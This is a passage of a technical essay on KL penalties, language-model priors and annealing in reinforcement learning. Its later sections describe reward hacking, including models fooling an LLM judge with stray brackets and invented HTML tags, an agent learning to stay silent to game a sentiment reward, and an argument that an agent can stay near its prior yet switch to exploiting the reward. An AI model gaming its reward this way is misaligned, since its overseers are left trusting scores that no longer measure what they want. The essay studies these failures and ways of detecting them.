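| Weight on hinted attempts | Average accuracy on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No hints (GRPO alone) | 47.6% |
| Fixed | 45.0% |
| Linear decay | 48.3% |
| Exponential decay in stages | 51.3% |
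| Set by results | 53.8% |

These figures are for a model of 8 billion parameters, tested without hints. A fixed weight did worse than no hints. In Wang and colleagues' explanation, the hinted attempts keep producing a strong learning signal, but what the model learns shifts toward solving problems with hints. Fading the hints according to results beat the better preset schedule by 2.5 points. But in the kickstarting experiments, the final scores of six preset schedules spanned about 10 points, so a better-chosen schedule might have closed part of this gap.

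The study is only indirect evidence about action priors. A hint is text in a prompt and assigns no probabilities to actions, and $\beta$ controls how much the model learns from hinted attempts, not which actions it takes. The hints also came from correct solutions. Misleading hints would leave the problems unsolved and keep $\beta$ high, which is the same trap as in the key game. If every hinted attempt failed, a high $\beta$ would do little harm, because the model would learn nothing from those attempts under GRPO, but it wouldn't help either.

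### Counting visits in tree search

Counting how often the agent has tried each action removes the dependence on reward. The best-known example comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which plans a move by imagining what could follow it. Each *simulation* starts at the current state, called the root, and follows promising actions until it reaches a state the search has not yet examined. It estimates the value of that state and updates the average value of every action along the way. Game-playing systems of the AlphaZero family choose which action to follow by a rule called PUCT:

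$$\arg\max_a \left[ Q(a) + c\, p(a)\, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)} \right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the state, $n(a)$ is the number that took action $a$, and $c$ is the exploration constant. An action's prior term shrinks each time the search takes that action and grows with $\sqrt N$ while the search takes others.

In the key game with $c = 1$, the search first tries the oven after about 570 simulations, though this number depends heavily on the details of the setup. By then the desk's prior term has shrunk to 0.04, which gives the desk a score of 0.24, and the oven's prior term has grown to $0.01 \times \sqrt{570} = 0.24$.

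| Key game with $c = 1$, except as noted | Simulations before the first search of the oven |
|---|---|
| As given | about 570 |
| Desk and drawer both worth 0 | about 100 |
| $c = 2$ | about 250 |
| Oven's prior 0.001 | about 42,000 |
| Oven's prior 0 | never |

Cutting the oven's prior tenfold multiplies the wait by more than 70, because growth in the square root of $N$ has to make up for the smaller prior. The same cut has a much smaller effect under a KL penalty, where only the logarithm of the prior odds matters.

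Many searches stop far short of 570 simulations; a common budget for Atari video games is 50 per move. Finding the oven isn't enough either, because the agent chooses its real move by visit counts. The desk has about 550 visits by simulation 570, so even though every later simulation goes to the oven, the oven doesn't overtake the desk until about simulation 1,120.

The same rule can also choose real actions. The term for a neglected action grows without limit, so the agent eventually tries every action in the prior's support and can't lock in. In the key game, it would first look in the oven after about 570 rounds, having lost about 460 in reward. It would then search only the oven until about round 26,000, when the drawer's term would have grown enough for the agent to try the drawer again.

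Simulated visits can be weaker evidence than real ones. In chess, a simulation follows the exact rules of the game. But if an agent learned its model of a house without ever opening the oven, a simulated search of the oven returns only the model's prediction. The visit counts then weaken the prior in favour of a value that no observation supports. In systems that build a new search tree for every move, the counts restart from zero, so the prior regains its full weight.

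### PUCT as a fading KL penalty

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that PUCT approximately solves a problem with a KL penalty. Let $|A|$ be the number of actions, and define

$$\hat\pi(a) = \frac{1 + n(a)}{|A| + N}, \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt N}{|A| + N}.$$

$\hat\pi$ is the share of visits that each action has received, counting one extra visit per action. With these definitions, the PUCT score becomes

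$$Q(a) + \lambda_N\, \frac{p(a)}{\hat\pi(a)}.$$

This is the derivative, with respect to the probability of action $a$, of the penalised objective

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

at $\pi = \hat\pi$. So each simulation adds a visit to the action that would raise the objective fastest. The penalty is the forward KL divergence, so the exact solution is the best policy under the forward penalty, not the tilted policy. If this solution stayed fixed during the search, the visit shares would be within $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$ of it, or 0.07 for three actions and 25 simulations.

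The strength $\lambda_N$ falls roughly as $c/\sqrt N$. In the key game it is 0.18 after 25 simulations and 0.04 after 570. A strength of 0.18 would be low enough if the agent knew the true values, because the exact policy would then search the oven 78% of the time. The search fails at 25 simulations because none of them has tried the oven, so its estimated value is still zero.

The exact policy responds to a discovery much faster than the visit counts do. When the search first finds that the oven is worth 1, at about simulation 570, the exact policy immediately gives the oven a probability of 95%, while the oven has only one of the 570 visits. Grill and colleagues therefore used the exact policy instead of visit counts to choose real moves and train the prior, and sampled from it during the search instead of applying PUCT. Sampling also makes it possible to try an improbable action early.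 If the values of the desk and drawer are already known, about one in five searches of 50 simulations would try the oven, whereas PUCT would never try it in that many simulations.

They compared this version with MuZero, a member of the AlphaZero family that learns its own model of the game. On Ms Pacman, with up to 18 actions, the new version was clearly better with five simulations per move. From about 24 simulations onward, the two did about equally well, although the new version kept an advantage at 50 simulations on several other Atari games. These experiments support the claim that visit counts summarize a short search poorly. They don't measure recovery from a wrong prior, because the system learned its own prior and nobody deliberately made it wrong.

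### Retraining the prior

A system can also revise the prior itself, so that the next search starts from a better one. AlphaZero trains its prior to match the visit counts, so an action that the search neglects gets an even lower prior. With 25 simulations in the key game, the search visits the desk 24 times, the drawer once and the oven never, so training pushes the oven's prior from 0.01 toward zero. Grill and colleagues point out this problem for actions that need a large budget to be sampled even once. Training toward their exact policy would set the oven's target at 0.005, which is lower than the original prior but above zero.

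Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, retrain a language model on learned values instead of visit counts. Their system also has a *world model*, a neural network that learns to predict the game's future states, rewards and values, and that has its own policy. The system chooses each move as follows:

1. The language model reads the recent history of the game and writes a short analysis without committing to an action. It then scores every valid action by the average log-probability of its tokens, and these scores become the prior $\pi_{\mathrm{LLM}}$.
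2. The system mixes this prior equally with the world model's policy:

$$P_{\text{root}}(a) = 0.5\, \pi_{\mathrm{WM}}(a) + 0.5\, \pi_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a).$$

3. A tree search runs 25 simulations, using $P_{\text{root}}$ at the root and only the world model's policy deeper in the tree. The imagined states deeper down have no text for the language model to read.
4. The agent draws its move according to the visit counts.

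The mixture gives some early protection against a wrong prior. If an untrained world model had a uniform policy in the key game, the oven's prior at the root would rise from 0.01 to 0.17, and with $c = 1$ the search would try the oven by the eighth simulation. But the world model learns its policy from the searches, and the protection disappears if it also comes to give the oven a low probability. The mixture weight stays at 0.5, so within each search, only the visit counts reduce the language model's influence.

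Training alternates between the two models. In text games, 2,000 updates of the world model precede every 200 updates of the language model. The language model learns from the *advantage* of each action taken,

$$A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n v(s_{t+n}) - v(s_t),$$

where $v$ is the world model's value for a state. The first two terms are the reward over the next $n$ steps plus the estimated value of the state reached, and the last is what the world model expected at the start. A positive advantage makes the action more probable, and a negative one makes it less so.

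An agent that has only searched the desk would expect 0.2 and get 0.2, so the advantage would be zero and the prior would stay wrong. The first real search of the oven would have an advantage of 0.8 and correct the prior. So the agent still has to try the action for retraining to help. A KL penalty toward the original language model also limits how far the prior can move, unless someone resets the reference policy.

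Another component of the training signal, as printed, could work against recovery. In text games, half of the signal is a bonus for writing in the required format, regardless of which action the agent took. Because the search chose those actions, a constant bonus in effect trains the language model to imitate the search, including by giving little weight to actions the search hasn't tried.

### What PriorZero gained

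Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero, using a 3-billion-parameter language model, with UniZero, which has the same world model and search but no language model. They tested both on four games from Jericho, a standard collection of text adventures. In Acorncourt and Omniquest, PriorZero reached high scores much earlier than UniZero. In Zork I, the longest of the four, PriorZero's final score was higher. In Detective, UniZero led at first, but PriorZero later overtook it.

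In one example from Detective, the language model corrected the world model. The agent kept walking north into a closet and south out again. The world model assigned a probability of 0.59 to going north and 0.24 to going west, while the language model assigned 0.95 to going west. The mixture assigned about 0.60 to going west, and the agent left the loop. Here, unlike in the key game, the prior was right and the learned policy was wrong.

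The second benchmark was BabyAI, where an agent in a grid of rooms follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". With a 7-billion-parameter language model, PriorZero averaged 0.82 over 18 levels, compared with 0.79 for UniZero. The largest difference was on the SynthLoc level, whose instructions include phrases such as "to the left of". PriorZero scored 0.96 there and UniZero scored zero.

That level alone would raise the average by 0.05, more than the whole gap of 0.03. If the figures are comparable, UniZero was slightly better on average across the other 17 levels. Yet the paper reports UniZero ahead on only one level, by 0.995 to 0.96. The mismatch may arise because the overall averages use three random seeds and the curves for individual levels use two. Either way, the evidence for a broad improvement on BabyAI is weak.

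The search was still essential after retraining. On several levels that require a sequence of subgoals, the retrained language model scored about zero by itself, while the full system scored at least 0.90.

Xiong and colleagues tested the retraining with two variants of the system on Detective and Zork I. With a frozen language model, the agent learned quickly at first, especially in Zork I, but plateaued below the full system's level. In the other variant, the language model trained from the start, before the world model had learned useful values. Performance was mediocre in Detective and collapsed completely in Zork I. They argue that an untrained world model produces value estimates that are mostly noise, and that training on them damages what the language model already knew. The full system avoids this by training the world model for a while first.

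This explanation is plausible, but the main comparisons used only three seeds and the failed variants only one, so a single collapse could be partly bad luck. The experiments also don't show that retraining the prior is better than fading its weight, because none of the reported ablations reduced the frozen prior's weight of 0.5 during training. Kickstarting had the same plateau with a constant weight on a frozen teacher, and fading that weight was enough to remove the plateau.

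### Fading by uncertainty

A rule for adjusting the prior based on uncertainty can use either the agent's uncertainty about its value estimates or the language model's uncertainty about its advice, but neither reliably detects a wrong prior.

One option is to fade the prior as the agent becomes more certain. In the key game, an agent that has searched the desk 100 times is sure of the desk's value but knows nothing about the oven's. If the prior fades separately for each action, it keeps its full weight on the oven, where it is wrong. If it fades as the agent's overall policy settles, it disappears while the oven's estimated value is still zero, and the agent locks in its current policy. Uncertainty helps only if the agent treats it as a reason to try the oven, as in optimistic exploration.

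Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, use the agent's uncertainty to decide when to consult a language model. They test a trained agent on FrozenLake, the grid game with holes, and run its network 100 times at every step with a random fifth of its units switched off. If $\bar p$ is the average of the 100 resulting policies, the paper's two measures of uncertainty add up to its entropy,

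$$-\sum_a \bar p(a) \ln \bar p(a).$$

The system queries the language model for an action when this number exceeds a threshold. This test detects indecision rather than error, so an agent that confidently heads for the wrong place would never trigger a query.

The language model did not improve performance on new maps of the same size as those in training, and on the 8-by-8 maps a 3-billion-parameter model lowered the average reward from 0.79 to 0.71. Combining the language model with the agent did help on maps of a different size, where the reward reached 0.95. The language models on their own scored close to zero on the test maps.

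Each language model had its own tuned threshold. Models of 3 to 14 billion parameters needed thresholds above 0.9 (the maximum for four moves is 1.39) to keep their unreliable advice from hurting the agent's performance. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, worked with a threshold of 0.12 on one map size, so the agent consulted it at nearly every step. But the prompt included the agent's own choice as an "autopilot" suggestion, and the model may often have just approved it.

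Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, use the language model's uncertainty instead. The agent draws its actions from

$$(1-H)\, p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a) + H\, \pi(a),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $H$ is the entropy of the language model's advice on a scale from 0 to 1. They average the advice over several passes with random parts of the model switched off, to make it less overconfident.

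This rule fails when the language model is confidently wrong. In the key game, the prior's entropy is 0.33 on this scale, so the language model gets two-thirds of the weight. Even if the agent's own policy always searched the oven, the mixture would search it only 33% of the time. With a prior of 0.99 on the desk, 0.009 on the drawer and 0.001 on the oven, it would search the oven only about 5% of the time. More experience doesn't help, because $H$ depends only on the language model.

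Shoaeinaeini and Harrison acknowledge that a model can be highly confident and wrong. In their task, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. When the advice was wrong, the model's uncertainty exceeded 50% in 80% of cases on the larger of two grids and in 75% on the smaller one. The rest of the wrong advice was therefore fairly confident. The agent also did worse on the smaller grid, although it was easier, and they attribute this to greater overconfidence.

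Their method still beat linear fading. The area under the reward curve was 4,319 with uncertainty weighting, 2,978 with linear fading and 938 with no guidance. But the advisor, a BERT model trained on an expert program's actions, was right about 90% of the time, so linear fading removed a good advisor that uncertainty weighting kept in control until the end. Omitting the repeated passes lowered the area only to 4,240. All runs used the same random seed, so this small difference could be chance.

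### Asking whether advice would change the outcome

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, rely on neither kind of uncertainty alone. Before consulting the language model, their agent predicts the possible answers and estimates how much reward it would gain by acting on them. It asks only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds the cost of asking. A second check then decides whether the agent may follow the answer. If $L(a)$ and $U(a)$ are lower and upper bounds on the value of an action, advice $a$ passes when

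$$L(a) \ge \max_b U(b) - \epsilon.$$

This check does not use the language model's confidence. Suppose the agent knows that the desk is worth 0.2 and that the oven could be worth anything from 0 to 1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, advice to search the desk fails because 0.2 is below $1 - \epsilon = 0.9$. Advice to search the oven would also fail, because the oven's lower bound is 0. The check can therefore stop a confident mistake, but the agent has to explore the oven without the model's advice.

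The protection was only partial because the bounds were approximate. When Shihab and colleagues corrupted some of the advice, the check accepted 47% of the corrupted answers and 65% of the correct ones. With half the answers corrupted, switching the check off raised the reward slightly, because the check had also blocked so many correct answers. In a simpler simulated task, the check accepted 18% of wrong answers, while a rule based only on the variance of the agent's value estimates accepted all of them.

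The main experiments used two BabyAI tasks with 20 seeds and 60 episodes each. The results here are for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model gave almost the same results.

| When the agent asks | GoToObj: reward | Calls | GoToLocal: reward | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When it is uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
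| When the predicted gain exceeds the cost | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Always asking was worse than never asking on both tasks because the advice kept overriding a policy that was improving. Asking when uncertain also scored below never asking. The predicted-gain rule helped on GoToObj but made no significant difference on GoToLocal, where it failed to detect that its calls were useless and made 59 of them.

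The researchers then tested a simple schedule that made the same number of calls, all early in training. Its reward was statistically indistinguishable from that of the predicted-gain rule on both tasks and with both language models. The evidence was useful for deciding how many calls to make, since the schedule took that number from the rule, but using it to time each call had no measurable benefit over making them all early.

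## When the reward is wrong and the prior is right

Every rule for fading the prior assumes that the agent's reward measures what people want. Suppose instead that the reward in the key game comes from a metal detector, which the oven triggers because it is made of metal. Every search of the oven now earns a measured reward of 1.0, but there is no key inside, so the search is worth nothing. The desk and the drawer are still worth 0.2 and 0.1. With fully learned values, the tilted policy gives these results.

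| Prior strength $\lambda$ | Searches of the oven | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.178 | 48.6% | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.21 | 0.19 |

A prior strength of 0.1 let the agent recover from a wrong prior, but when the reward is wrong instead, the agent wastes nearly every round at that strength. If the prior fades to zero and the agent has tried the oven, it searches the oven forever while receiving a perfect measured reward.

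The case for keeping the prior rests on the premises that measured reward is often a flawed proxy for what people want, and that a language model trained on human text gives low probability to behaviour people would find odd. If exploiting a flaw in the reward usually takes odd behaviour, the prior makes exploitation less likely, and annealing the prior removes that protection. Either premise can fail. Some rewards are nearly exact, such as a program that checks a sum, and a language model may give high probability to an exploit, in which case its prior does not discourage it.

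### Training language models on a flawed reward

The clearest evidence comes from training language models by reinforcement learning. The model's answer is the action, and the model before this training is the reference policy. People can't rate millions of answers, so developers often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its score as the reward.

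In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training pushes such a score too far. A large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and smaller reward models learned from its judgements. As a language model trained on a smaller model's score, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

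$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

which peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

How far a policy can safely move should depend on how much is known about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. If $M$ is the number of human comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

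$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of $M$. If it is too small, possible gains are lost, and if it is too large, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%.

This is also a rule for annealing, but it is based on different evidence from the earlier rules. Only new information about what people want justifies weakening the prior, and further rounds of collecting the same proxy reward provide none. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people, the best true reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, as predicted, although $\ln M$ fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed language model, so they have not yet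 shown that the rule holds when a policy is trained.

### What a KL penalty protects against

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared the penalty's effects under a reliable reward and an exploitable one. The researchers trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics. The reliable reward came from a fixed rule that checked the final answer. The exploitable reward came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that scored answers from 1 to 5, with the correct answer in its prompt. The table gives true accuracy on test problems.

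| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model ended up far worse at mathematics than before training, and the KL penalty prevented this. With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's.

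The gradient penalty did best in all four columns, although it doesn't refer to the starting model. It discourages policies whose measured reward changes sharply when the model's parameters change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks in the measured reward, where such sharp changes occur. Their proof assumes continuous actions, but text is made of discrete tokens, and they acknowledge that the method could favour a flaw with a broad peak. Still, the result shows that staying close to the prior is not the only way to guard against a bad reward.

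A more basic limitation of a KL penalty is that it bounds how much the policy changes but not in which direction, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly notes that the penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward without repairing the reward.

This follows from the tilted policy, under which answers with equal reward keep their prior odds at every $\lambda$. If the reward accepts both a right answer and a wrong one, the penalty protects against the wrong one only to the extent that the starting model already made it less likely.

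Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found a case where a KL penalty does harm. They trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each. In the starting model, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training without a penalty reduced that share to 2.5%, because the problems share parameters and the checker penalised any given wrong answer on most of them. Adding a KL penalty of strength 0.3 brought the share back to its original level and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

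The effect reversed when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer. In that case, training with a larger learning rate raised the share of wrong answers by 60 percentage points. A penalty is useful only if the starting model's mixture of right and wrong answers is better than the one training would reach. Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers in the training data of a model far smaller than any in practical use, so the sizes of these effects may differ in practice.

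### How an agent can stay close to the prior and still misbehave

A more worrying possibility is that the penalty fails even when the people whose behaviour the prior imitates would never use the exploit. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue this for an idealised prior. Their argument has these premises:

- The measured reward differs from what the designers want, so near-maximal reward probably involves something bad.
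- The prior comes from a Bayesian predictor that has watched trusted people act. It considers every computable explanation of their behaviour and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs.
- In a situation unlike any it has seen, the predictor cannot rule out that people would start to behave differently.
- "Maximise the reward" takes only a short program to describe, so the predictor gives this change of behaviour a meaningful probability.

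The proof pairs each explanation of past behaviour with a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event $E$ and then switches to maximising reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, since $E$ has never happened. If the variant's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. An agent that waits for $E$ and then makes the switch therefore has a total KL divergence from the predictor of at most

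$$\Delta = c + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) \ \text{bits}.$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the reward function, $v$ is the level of reward the agent aims for, $\xi$ is the probability the predictor gave to the history so far, and $c$ is a constant.

The agent incurs the penalty for switching only once. Suppose $\Delta$ is 20 bits, or 13.9 in the natural-logarithm units used so far (*nats*). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 1.39 in reward, and an agent that gains an extra 0.01 per step recovers this in 139 steps. In the earlier ten-step task, the total penalty for overriding a prior that was wrong in all ten states was very large, because the agent incurred 4.6 nats at each step. But a predictor that conditions on the history adjusts after the first strange action, so the penalty for further strange actions is small.

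More data on people's behaviour barely helps. It affects the bound mainly by raising $K(E)$, because the simplest events will already have happened. But the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral served as both the student and the reference policy. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens, because they could not find a workable strength for an ordinary KL penalty. A weak penalty had no effect once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning.

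The agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher sent an empty message, the reply was also empty, which counts as neutral and scores 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used little of the budget. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. Making the conversation longer with the same total budget did not make silence rarer, and with a 20-nat budget silence became more common. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average divergence per token is small.

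A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues judge that real teachers fall silent this way even less often, but that is a guess about the training data. They also did not confirm that strategies with near-maximal reward are simple in general, and no real language model is the ideal predictor that the theorem assumes. The experiment supports the narrower claim that continuing simple, repetitive behaviour adds little divergence from a language model, whether or not people behave that way.

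The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic prior. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of those explanations is correct and people never take an action, the prior gives that action zero probability, and no agent with a finite penalty can take it. Excluding actions is the worst fault a prior can have when the reward is right, but here it protects against a wrong reward. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute this prior for a large model.

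### When success depends on leaving the prior

The arithmetic experiments in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* show the downside of keeping the agent close to the prior when the reward is right. The researchers trained a small language model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to $N$ digits, writing out each step. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Because the reward checked the sum itself, there was little need for a prior to protect against errors in the reward.

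Success depended on a few *critical tokens*. A model that had only seen three-digit numbers, for example, tended to drop a digit when it copied a four-digit number into its working. Once it made such an error, the final answer was always wrong. The original model was also much less certain at these tokens than elsewhere. The paper's certainty-weighted penalty uses this difference. With $J$ as the original model's certainty and $\beta$ as an adjustable exponent, it is

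$$\mathbb{E}\left[J(s)^{\beta}\, \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)}\right], \qquad J(s) = \frac{H_{\max} - H(s)}{H_{\max}}.$$

$H(s)$ is the entropy of the original model's prediction in state $s$, and $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy possible. In the model trained on up to seven digits, certainty at critical tokens was 0.13 below average. If certainty was 0.87 at those tokens and close to 1 elsewhere, $\beta = 10$ would cut the penalty at critical tokens to about a quarter and leave it almost unchanged at other tokens.

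On eight-digit additions, this model learned much better with the modified penalty than with the standard one. Its probability of writing the right token at two critical points rose and stayed high, whereas under the standard penalty it often fell back to its starting value. The advantage held across a wide range of $\beta$ values. These results come from one small model on one simple task, but they isolate the mechanism unusually well.

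The arithmetic results also conflict with Cohen and colleagues' argument about unfamiliar situations, where a good predictor is uncertain. The arithmetic model needs a weak penalty in these situations to discover what to do, but the same weak penalty can let an agent with a flawed reward reach an exploit. As Rudner and colleagues found with robots, an overconfident prior penalises good and bad departures alike, so it doesn't resolve the conflict.

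### Dropping the penalty and resetting the reference

Many developers of reasoning models have concluded that their rewards are reliable enough to do without a KL penalty. Their models train on mathematics or programming problems whose answers are checked by a program. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that the training recipe DAPO removed the penalty to improve performance. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also removed it, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability.

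An automatic check is not a complete safeguard, though. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics without a penalty. Between 250 and 1,000 updates, its accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth of the problems and rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest fifth. Both changes are small, but the model gained reward on easy problems while getting worse on those where it had the most room to improve.

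Other developers keep the penalty but update the reference policy. Liu and colleagues' ProRL recipe periodically resets the reference to the current model. They say this avoids the loss of performance, while the penalty continues to prevent overfitting and stabilise long training runs. In theory, this is a form of annealing. If each stage of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the policy by another factor of $e^{Q/\lambda}$, so after $i$ stages the result is the original prior tilted with strength $\lambda/i$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ in the key game, the agent searches the oven 5% of the time after the first stage, then 20%, 56%, 86% and 97% after the next four. Although $\lambda$ stays at 0.5, by the fifth stage the penalty protects against a faulty metal detector no better than a fixed strength of 0.1 would.

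In practice, resets did more than weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts, again with a gold reward model in place of people. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones 78% of the time, compared with 62% under a fixed penalty, and no fixed strength matched this. They attribute the gain to long training between resets, which led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. But resets made no difference for one of the four models, and they did worse than a fixed penalty (49% against 53%) for a 3-billion-parameter model on a general instruction-following task.

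### The penalty intended and the penalty applied

Evidence about KL penalties is harder to interpret because many programs do not apply the penalty their developers intended. An answer can have hundreds of tokens, so a program can't sum over all possible answers to compute the divergence. It estimates the divergence from answers the model has written. Two common estimates for a sampled action $a$ are

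$$k_1 = \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}, \qquad k_3 = \frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)} - 1 - \ln\frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

Both estimates are right on average, but training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an accurate estimate of the penalty doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient. The result also depends on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss as a separate term. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the four combinations of estimate and placement by training language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics.

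| Estimate | Where it enters | Gradient correct on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| $k_1$ | Loss | No | Unstable |
| $k_3$ | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| $k_3$ | Loss | No | Stable |

Adding $k_1$ to the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. GRPO uses the combination in the last row. Shah and colleagues found that configurations with a correct gradient produced models that did better on mathematics and on other tasks.

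The key game illustrates the error in GRPO's version. Suppose the agent searches the oven 97% of the time, while the prior gives that action a probability of 1%. The intended penalty pushes the agent's probability down with a weight of $\ln(0.97/0.01) = 4.6$. With $k_3$ in the loss, the weight is only $1 - 0.01/0.97 = 0.99$, and it can never exceed 1, however improbable the action is under the prior. When the agent samples the desk, which it rarely does, the weight is about −30 instead of the intended −3.4, so the correction comes in rare, large updates.

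For a single choice, the average of these corrections turns out to be the gradient of the forward divergence. Using the fact that $\sum_a \pi(a)\nabla \ln \pi(a) = 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\left(1 - \frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)}\right)\nabla \ln \pi(a)\right] = -\sum_a p(a)\,\nabla \ln \pi(a) = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi).$$

A developer who intends to use the reverse penalty at $\lambda = 0.5$ expects the agent to search the oven 5% of the time, but the best policy under the forward penalty searches it 40% of the time. The extra searching helps if the key is in the oven and is harmful if the oven only sets off the detector.

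The calculation assumes that the samples come from the current policy. Large training runs often reuse answers from slightly older versions of the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's KL term weights these answers incorrectly. Their corrected algorithm beat DAPO by up to 6 percentage points on competition mathematics. It also limits extreme weights and updates the reference policy during training, so the correction may account for only part of the gain.

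### Telling a discovery from an exploit

An oven that contains the key and an oven that triggers the detector without containing it have the same prior probability, 0.01, and the same measured reward, 1.0. Any rule that sets the agent's behaviour from those two numbers must treat the two ovens alike. More searches don't help, because a systematic fault recurs each time and makes the agent more certain of the wrong value. Fading the prior in response to reward, visit counts or the agent's uncertainty therefore helps the agent learn exploits as readily as real discoveries.

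Suppose the key really has a 1% chance of being in the oven, and an oven without a key has a 1% chance of triggering the detector. After a reading of 1.0, Bayes' rule gives odds of a discovery against a fault of 0.01 to $0.99 \times 0.01$, or about even. The less likely a discovery is, the more reliable the reward has to be before anyone should believe it.

A second check changes this if its errors are independent of the detector's. Suppose someone opens the oven to look, and would mistake some other object for the key 5% of the time. If they report seeing the key, the odds rise to about 20 to 1. A second metal detector of the same kind would add nothing. In the experiments with the language-model judge, the fixed rule was such a check, since accuracy measured by the rule fell while the judge's score kept rising. For a program that passes its tests, a similar check is a set of tests not used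 in training.

Reading some of the agent's output is another independent check. A reader would easily notice the stray HTML tags and the silent teacher. Ackermann and colleagues also saw the gradient of the reward grow as their model began to exploit the judge. Tracking that gradient could give a warning with little extra work, although it would miss an exploit with a broad peak.

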